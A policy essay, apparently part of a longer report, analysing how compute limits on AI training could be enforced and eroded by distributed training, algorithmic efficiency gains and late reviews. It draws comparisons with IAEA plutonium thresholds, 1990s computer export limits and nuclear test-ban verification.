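A violator could split a training run among several facilities, each too small to find. In ordinary training, chips share their updates after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections.

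Newer methods need much less communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites combine their results only occasionally. In tests, one such method, DiLoCo, reduced communication up to 500-fold with a small loss of performance. Sites can also compress what they send. Training a model to reason is even easier to spread across sites, since many machines can work on practice problems separately.

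Splitting training across more sites requires more extra compute. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Its extrapolation, which it calls naive, gives a sixfold loss at 10,000 sites. Both figures fit a penalty of about n^0.2 for n sites. If that rule holds, eight facilities of 10,000 H100s each could do the work of about 53,000 in one place. The crossing time for the 10^27 example at g = 3 would fall from 2.3 years to 0.8.

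The same rule suggests that fourteen clusters of 16 H100s could match a 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days. Under MIRI's draft they would count as a single cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection.

By December 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models overall. Such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects the growth to continue for some years but doubts that these projects will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier, but considers the trend unfavourable for monitoring.

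A network with less computing power than frontier developers use could still exceed a limit as low as MIRI's. Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found, was running at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, fast enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in 13 days.

Dividing a run among several sites doesn't hide it if the sites are still large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would average more than 800 MW each, far above the minimum that satellites can detect. Smaller sites are harder to see, but every additional one needs staff, purchases and network traffic, any of which could reveal the whole operation.

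*The Closing Window* suggests several countermeasures, starting with a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters. MIRI's cap of 1,280 gigabytes makes it harder for each site to hold a full copy of a very large model. But some developers already split a single model between machines, and Epoch AI describes one with 8 billion parameters. The memory limit will become less useful if they can split much larger models this way.

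Governments could also lower the cluster threshold, but this would mean more intrusive searches. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled violator might disguise it. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator could combine a little hidden work in a declared data centre with a small undeclared cluster, keeping each below its detection target. They suggest setting both targets at half the size of the violation that inspectors want to catch. By the same logic, the targets would have to be much lower to catch a violator who splits work across many sites.

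### Consumer hardware

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents Mueller's objection to compute limits as the strongest sceptical position. Mueller argues that AI training is only a form of distributed computing, and that governments would need total control of the world's computing infrastructure to govern it. According to the paper, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

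Mueller's objection is strongest once ordinary computers are enough, and the crossing formula gives a rough estimate of when that might be. In the 10^27 example, a single H100 could complete the run in 90 days after 10.7 years at g = 3 or 5.1 years at g = 10. A gaming card a tenth as fast could do so after about 13 or 6 years. These dates are very speculative. They assume the trend continues through a millionfold reduction in compute, and nobody knows whether a model small enough to train on one card could have the capability.

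Many consumer machines working together could be enough much sooner. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins on donated computers, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is twenty times MIRI's limit and roughly what 2,500 H100s could do in the same time. But a volunteer project has to recruit in public, so a government that wanted to shut one down could easily find it. Consumer hardware is a greater danger when one person owns enough of it to avoid recruiting others.

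### The margin needed for late reviews

A compute limit can also fail in facilities that inspectors know about. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls below the limit before anyone lowers it, a developer can lawfully train a model with that capability.

Suppose the parties revise the limit at a fixed interval, and each new value takes effect some time after the measurements behind it. Just before the next revision takes effect, the evidence for the current limit is as old as the interval and the delay together. To stay safe until then, the limit needs a margin of at least

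M = g^(interval + delay)

With a yearly review and a six-month delay, the exponent is 1.5. The table also shows how long a hundredfold margin would last if nobody revised the limit.

| Efficiency factor | Margin needed for yearly review with six months' delay | Life of a hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5× | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 32× | 2.0 years |
| 20 | 89× | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 465× | 1.1 years |

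The margin also has to cover other errors, and their effects multiply. At g = 3, the review lag and one discovery as large as the transformer together require a margin of about 37 times. A hundredfold margin would still be enough if the original estimate of the dangerous level of compute was up to 2.7 times too high. At g = 10, the lag and the discovery require a margin of about 230 times, so a hundredfold margin could fail even if the original estimate was right.

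Faster reviews would greatly reduce the margin needed. With a review every three months and a delay of one month, the margin would be 1.4 at g = 3 and 2.2 at g = 10. If the parties waited for MIRI's three-yearly conferences and took six months to act, they would need margins of 47 and about 3,200.

### Timetables when the rate is uncertain

A fixed timetable reduces the limit by some factor s each year, so the margin shrinks only by the difference between the timetable and actual progress. If g is greater than s, a margin M lasts

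ln M / ln(g / s)

years. With a timetable of 3× a year, a hundredfold margin would last 3.8 years at g = 10, almost twice as long as without a timetable. It would last 2.4 years at g = 20 and 1.5 at g = 60. With a timetable of 10× a year, it would last 6.6 years at g = 20 and 2.6 at g = 60. Even a timetable that proves too slow is therefore much better than waiting for the next vote, but none of these rates is safe by itself across the range of published estimates.

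Governments could lower the thresholds very quickly to be safe, but they would then have to restrict and monitor much more activity. At 10× a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^21 in three years, an amount that a single H100 performs in 12 days. The ban would then cover work by small companies and university groups. If a cluster threshold fell at the same rate, from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100 in two years, the number of data centres to monitor would rise from at most about 1,300 to at least 10,000.

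These burdens would fall mainly on people who obey the law. Once the limit is below the detection floor, lowering it further doesn't help inspectors find a violator who has already hidden his chips. It does oblige honest owners to register smaller clusters, which leaves fewer chips for thieves or smugglers to obtain. That benefit has to justify the extra inspections.

MIRI compares setting a limit to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. The analogy is a good argument for a low starting limit, because governments can raise a limit that proves too strict but can't reliably delete every copy of a dangerous model. It is a weaker argument for lowering the limit very quickly, because reviews will show how fast methods are improving, and an agreement that bans obviously harmless work every year may lose the support it needs.

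### Comparing the responses

A low initial limit protects against lawful runs in declared facilities by giving reviewers time and preventing developers from openly training models that others could distil. But it doesn't change C0, g or F, so it does almost nothing to delay the date when a hidden facility becomes powerful enough. Setting the limit at 10^24 instead of 10^27 provides a thousandfold margin against late reviews, but it doesn't make 10,000 hidden chips any easier to find.

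Tracking chips from the factory keeps F from growing, and governments can start before they agree on any limit. *The Closing Window* suggests requiring new chips to report their location in order to function, and encouraging small buyers to rent chips in large data centres instead of owning them. It considers tracking new chips considerably easier than finding those companies have already sold. Starting early is valuable because every year without tracking adds to the number of chips that investigators must later find.

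Slowing research reduces g and could gain more time than any other measure, but only if combined with tracking. In the example with a floor of 10,000 H100s, reducing g from 3 to 1.2 extends the crossing time from 2.3 years to 14 if no new chips reach hidden sites, but only from 1.6 years to 3.9 if they do. Research limits are the least tested of these measures. The argument for trying them early is that governments can't undo a discovery. *The Closing Window* classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked hardware as difficult to reverse.

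Smaller chip stocks leave fewer chips to steal or divert. They also help if a country seizes its declared chips and openly breaks the agreement, a danger that detection can't address. With a million H100s, the country could perform 10^27 FLOP in 12 days at the assumed utilization, and after two years at g = 3 it could reach the same capability in little more than one day. Inspectors would know immediately, but other governments would have almost no time to respond. With 100,000 H100s, the country would need 117 days at first and 13 days after two years.

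MIRI's draft would let its Executive Council cap annual chip production at roughly what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Scher and colleagues also consider dismantling existing chips and their supply chain, which a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of current AI. That decision becomes harder to defend as efficiency improves and the time for a response shrinks.

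Chip tracking should probably come first among these measures, because it doesn't require anyone to know C0 or g, and the benefits of slower research and smaller stocks depend on it. But it can't make an agreement permanent. Baker and colleagues think governments probably can't block a fixed capability forever, and see monitoring as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If defenders needed more time, Baker and colleagues would consider limits on chip manufacturing and perhaps on computationally expensive experiments.

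Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will be enough and want an agreement that could last for decades. For the 10^27 example with 90-day runs and no growth in hidden computing power, an agreement could last thirty years only if efficiency improved by no more than 9% a year with a floor of 10,000 H100s, or 22% a year with a floor of 300.

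## Earlier regimes whose limits had to follow technology

No government has enforced a limit that had to fall severalfold every year. The closest precedents come from nuclear weapons and computer exports, where governments set numerical limits and then argued for decades about whether technology had made them outdated. Sometimes they changed a limit because the danger had changed, and sometimes because inspectors or customs officers could no longer enforce it.

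### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material from power stations and fuel plants to make bombs. Its inspectors use a measure called a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb. The IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

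The significant quantity is a detection target. At each plant, inspectors want to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted that much material or more during an accounting period. They also have to detect a diversion quickly, because a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, by the glossary's estimate. Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel would take one to three months.

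The IAEA traces its figures to a 1967 United Nations document. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran and Paine (1995) called the figures technically indefensible, even for a country's first bomb. They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20 kilotons (20,000 tons) of high explosive. Cochran and Paine calculated that the same design with only 3 kg would still yield about one kiloton, enough to cause severe blast damage across about forty city blocks. American designers had tested devices of about that yield in 1951, using 1 to 2 kg of plutonium.

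These are their estimates of the plutonium needed for a given yield, depending on the designer's skill:

| Yield | Low skill | Medium skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1.5 kg | 1 kg |
| 5 kilotons | 4 kg | 2.5 kg | 1.5 kg |
| 10 kilotons | 5 kg | 3 kg | 2 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3.5 kg | 3 kg |

Cochran and Paine wanted the IAEA to cut the significant quantity for plutonium to 1 kg. In its documents, the IAEA had treated smaller bombs as special cases that only nuclear powers could manage. Cochran and Paine replied that the necessary techniques were by then in the open literature, and that many of the countries under inspection had advanced nuclear industries. They also argued that the target should be well below the amount in one bomb, because a country could take a little from each of several plants. Baker and colleagues gave the same reason for setting AI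 detection targets below the size of the violation that matters.

Some experts wanted a smaller cut or none at all. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government, favoured 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, thought it unclear that terrorists could build bombs with so little material, and called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". A representative of the British company that extracted plutonium from spent fuel said the real aim was to shut down her industry, because refitting its plants to measure smaller amounts would be ruinously expensive.

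### Why the IAEA kept the figure

The IAEA did not claim that 8 kg was the minimum needed for a bomb. Its spokesman David Kyd told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high. He said member states set the figures and preferred higher ones partly because of cost. The IAEA was spending $68 million a year to inspect nuclear facilities, and he thought a lower standard could easily double that.

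The agency's formal reply to Cochran and Paine, which they printed with their report, was more guarded. Its head of safeguards wrote that repeated reviews had considered the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had found too little reason for a change. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size.

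The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the American Congress on science, reported in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that the IAEA would re-examine the significant quantity as part of a wider reform it was then preparing. Inspectors had discovered undeclared nuclear activities in countries that were supposed to have declared everything, and in 1997 the reform led to a model agreement that strengthened the IAEA's ability to find such activities. However, the agency left the significant quantity for plutonium at 8 kg.

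Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for its own purposes. If the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect plants about twice as often. Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded, so any change would start a political argument among the governments that fund the agency.

Cost was therefore at least as important as physics in keeping the figure unchanged. An AI agreement would face the same pressure, because the governments deciding whether to lower its limit would also pay for the extra inspections.

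### What measurement error already hides

At some plants, inspectors can't reliably detect the loss of even 8 kg of plutonium. Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to extract plutonium, are the hardest to check. Inspectors compare the amount that should be there with the amount they measure, and call the difference *material unaccounted for*. Small measurement errors produce a difference even when nobody has taken anything.

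Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of s kilograms. As the Office of Technology Assessment explains, if inspectors raise the alarm whenever more than 1.645s is missing, they will have a false alarm 5% of the time. They will then catch a diversion of 3.29s with 95% probability. If the error is a fixed fraction σ of the plutonium that passes through the plant, A, the smallest diversion they can reliably detect is

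E = 3.29 × σ × A

Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this formula in 1990 to the large plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports his result. With a measurement error of 1%, then the international standard, and one full inventory a year, E came to 246 kg, or more than thirty significant quantities.

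Miller's figure implies that about 7,500 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant each year and that the standard deviation of the measurement would be 75 kg. If someone removed 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. Removing 75 kg, enough for nine bombs by the IAEA's count, would set off the alarm only 26% of the time. To detect the loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, inspectors would need to measure the plant's plutonium to within 0.03%, or to within 0.004% for the 1 kg that Cochran and Paine proposed.

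Inspectors also use cameras and seals, which give them a better chance of catching a thief than the accounts alone would. But Cochran and Paine doubt that these measures would catch a careful diversion by the people who run the plant.

The IAEA once dealt openly with this problem. Alongside its target of 8 kg, it used an "accountancy verification goal" based on what instruments at each plant could detect. The agency's revised inspection criteria of 1991 omitted the term. Lyman reports that some people saw the omission as a move to stricter standards, but he thinks it could also have been a way of hiding how poor the measurements were.

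Some losses have taken years to explain. By 1994, a plant at Tokai in Japan that made reactor fuel from plutonium could not account for about 69 kg. Most of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the operator's instruments had an error of about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't rule out a diversion. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing the equipment, and in November 1996 announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

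A lower significant quantity could have forced an earlier clean-out. Cochran and Paine give the example of a plant where 15 kg of plutonium builds up in the equipment each year and the operator can measure it to within 10%. The uncertainty exceeds 1 kg within the first year and reaches about 8 kg after five. If the significant quantity were 1 kg instead of 8 kg, inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown four years sooner, even with the same instruments. A limit that inspectors can't fully verify can still be useful if it requires them to act on smaller uncertainties.

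### Where the plutonium comparison fails

Inspecting a large declared data centre resembles inspecting the plant at Rokkasho. Eight kilograms is about 0.1% of the plutonium that passes through the plant in a year, while a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 0.03% of the yearly capacity of 100,000 H100s. Computing should be easier to account for, because operators can record it exactly and inspectors can rerun parts of a job, which they can't do at a chemical plant. However, a dishonest operator could falsify the data centre's records.

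The greatest difference is how quickly the dangerous amount changes. A designer's skill reduces the plutonium needed for a fixed yield, just as an efficiency gain reduces the compute needed for a fixed capability. In the table above, going from low to high skill reduces the plutonium needed by only a factor of two for a yield of 20 kilotons, and by a factor of three for one kiloton. American designers knew the main techniques by the early 1950s.

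An error in the significant quantity therefore stays about the same size. If 8 kg was eight times too high in 1994, it is about eight times too high today. The IAEA could postpone its decision for decades because the amount of material a weapon requires hardly changed. A limit on AI training that was exactly right on the first day would be eight times too high after less than two years at g = 3, and after 11 months at g = 10. It would take 11 years only if research restrictions held progress to 1.2× a year.

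An outdated figure also has different legal consequences for nuclear material than for AI. Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide what to look for, but a country that diverts 5 kg of plutonium to a bomb has still broken its safeguards agreement, while a developer who trains a dangerous AI model below an outdated prohibition threshold has broken no rule.

Finally, a violator has to steal more plutonium for each additional bomb, whereas a hidden cluster can do one training run after another until its chips wear out. A small loss of chips is therefore a lasting problem, unlike a small loss of plutonium.

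### Export limits on fast computers

The United States has long restricted exports of powerful computers because other countries could use them to design weapons or break codes. In the 1990s, officials rated a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from its specifications. An exporter needed a license to sell certain countries a machine rated above the limit.

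Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart set out a method for choosing the limit in *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study for the American government. The limit should lie between the performance of the fastest computers whose spread governments can no longer control and the lowest performance that a dangerous use requires. If it is below that range, foreign buyers get the machines anyway and honest exporters lose sales. A limit above the range lets people with dangerous plans buy what they need legally. Once computers that governments cannot control are fast enough for a dangerous use, no limit can prevent that use.

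Goodman and his colleagues judged whether governments could control a computer by considering its size, its price, the number sold and the sales channels. Officials can track a room-sized machine that costs millions of dollars and depends on the manufacturer's engineers, but they have little hope of tracking a small one that dealers sell by the thousand. Expandable machines were a particular problem because a buyer could legally import a modest version and add processors later.

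In 1995, the study put the lower level at roughly 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to pass 7,000 within about two years. The Clinton administration set new limits in January 1996. Exporters to a group of countries that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian buyers. The civilian limit closely matched the level the study expected to become uncontrollable.

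The higher level was much harder to establish. American designers had developed most US nuclear weapons on computers slower than many on open sale by 1995, so export limits could no longer keep that basic capability out of reach, though they could still hinder more demanding work. In 1998, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, criticised the study for not assessing what the countries of concern could do with faster machines. Designers of an AI agreement also lack this kind of knowledge.

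### How the export limits rose

Congress tried to slow the loosening of the rules after Russian nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers without licenses. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the restricted group. The president could raise that level, but the change took effect only 180 days after he reported it to Congress.

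Ordinary computers soon overtook the limits. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer that the American government classified as a weapon. That year, President Clinton announced that the limit for military buyers in the restricted countries would rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. He announced further increases to 12,500 and then 28,000 in 2000, and to 85,000 in January 2001. A year later, President Bush announced an increase to 190,000. The limit had risen 95-fold in six years, slightly more than doubling each year on average.

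The General Accounting Office also concluded in 2000 that the system was ineffective because it considered each computer separately, while users could link many slower ones to do the work of a fast one. To avoid this mistake, MIRI's draft counts chips working on one job as a single cluster.

Officials raised the export limit because they could no longer stop the spread of machines at the old level, although the weapons that people could design with those machines were as dangerous as before. Manufacturers wanted every increase, but lowering an AI training limit would burden the companies it covers. How quickly Washington revised its export rules is therefore little evidence that governments could lower a training limit as quickly.

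Goodman and his colleagues' two levels correspond closely to the quantities that determine when monitoring of AI training fails. The lower level is the compute an undetected facility can use in one run, and the higher level is the compute a dangerous capability requires. For computer exports, only the lower level moved much, because processors improved while the calculations behind a given weapon stayed about the same. For AI, both can move, and at g = 3 the gap shrinks 4.8-fold a year if hidden sites get the newest chips.

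As the gap closed, export officials could stop controlling the less demanding uses and keep controlling the rest. This option is not available under an AI ban meant to block one catastrophic capability, because raising the limit above the compute that capability requires would make the dangerous run legal.

AI agreements have an advantage over the old export rules, which came to depend on restricting processors that many companies made for ordinary computers. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so an agreement could keep the lower level from rising by tracking every chip from the factory, instead of checking only those that cross a border.

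An export limit on computer speed mainly affects people who need results quickly, since others can run a slower computer for longer. A cluster threshold has the same weakness, but a limit on total operations does not.

### Limits on nuclear tests

In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial test ban that prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but the seismic waves from an underground test could be mistaken for those of an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites and eventually reduced its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

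Poor detection largely explains why the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban, though weapons laboratories' desire to continue testing was also an obstacle. An underground test could help a country develop a bomb as much as an open-air test could, and both superpowers kept testing underground for decades.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists could already detect far smaller explosions, but they had difficulty measuring yield accurately enough to show that a test was over the limit.

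An explosion in Nevada produces weaker distant seismic signals than one of the same size at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, because the hotter rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves. American analysts who relied on experience from Nevada overestimated Soviet yields, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better checks. Each could take on-site measurements of the other's tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons and inspect those planned to exceed 35. These levels worked like a monitoring threshold set below a ban, because inspectors were already present when a test came near the limit.

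AI inspectors could have a similar measurement problem. They may know that a facility is running but be unable to tell from its power use whether a job was just under the limit or well over it. If they don't trust the developer's records, they need direct access to the hardware.

### Lowering a limit as detection improves

The Office of Technology Assessment considered lower test limits in its 1988 report *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. It concluded that the United States could monitor Soviet tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence, even from outside Soviet territory. For tests between about 1 or 2 kilotons and 10 kilotons, monitors would need seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and rules that made cheating harder. Below that range, seismic stations would be much less useful.

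The main worry was that countries would conceal tests. Exploding a bomb in a very large underground cavity might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70, so that a 5-kiloton test looked like one of 0.07 kilotons. Larger bombs would need impractically large cavities. As with hidden AI facilities, the smallest violation that monitors could detect depended on how much effort the violator was willing to put into hiding it.

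This suggested a way to lower the limit in steps. Governments could start with a level they already knew how to monitor, install more stations and learn how waves travelled through the local rock. They could agree on a lower limit once they had confidence in the new system. The office acknowledged that some explosions would always be too small to detect reliably, but it thought a complete ban could still be worthwhile if governments decided that the benefits outweighed the military value of tests that small.

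Governments eventually negotiated a ban on nuclear explosions of any size instead of lowering the limit in steps. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 includes a worldwide monitoring network, but it has never entered into force.

An AI agreement that followed the stepwise approach would begin with a limit near 10^26 FLOP, about what 10,000 H100s can do in four months. It would lower the limit only as inspectors learned to find smaller facilities. Governments could verify each step, making it easier for rivals to trust one another. MIRI's draft instead begins at 10^24 FLOP, because Scher and colleagues based the limit on what they feared a model might do. They still consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised.

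The stepwise approach suited nuclear tests because governments lost little by waiting. A 5-kiloton explosion shook the ground as much in 1988 as in 1974, so every improvement in seismology let monitors find smaller tests. AI inspectors could improve quickly and still fall behind. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), after two years they would have to find clusters a ninth of the size to detect the same capability.

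The argument for tolerating undetectable tests also depends on small violations remaining unimportant. That assumption is reasonable for a tiny nuclear explosion, which has limited military value. For AI, it holds only until a dangerous capability needs so little compute that an undetected facility can supply it.

Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than AI training runs, for two reasons that better monitoring cannot change. Other countries can measure a test's seismic waves without the testing country's permission, but the heat and electricity use of a small data centre are hard to notice even from across the street. Developers can also already spread one training run across many small sites with only a moderate loss of efficiency, whereas a country cannot learn the same things about a bomb from a hundred one-kiloton explosions as from one 100-kiloton test.
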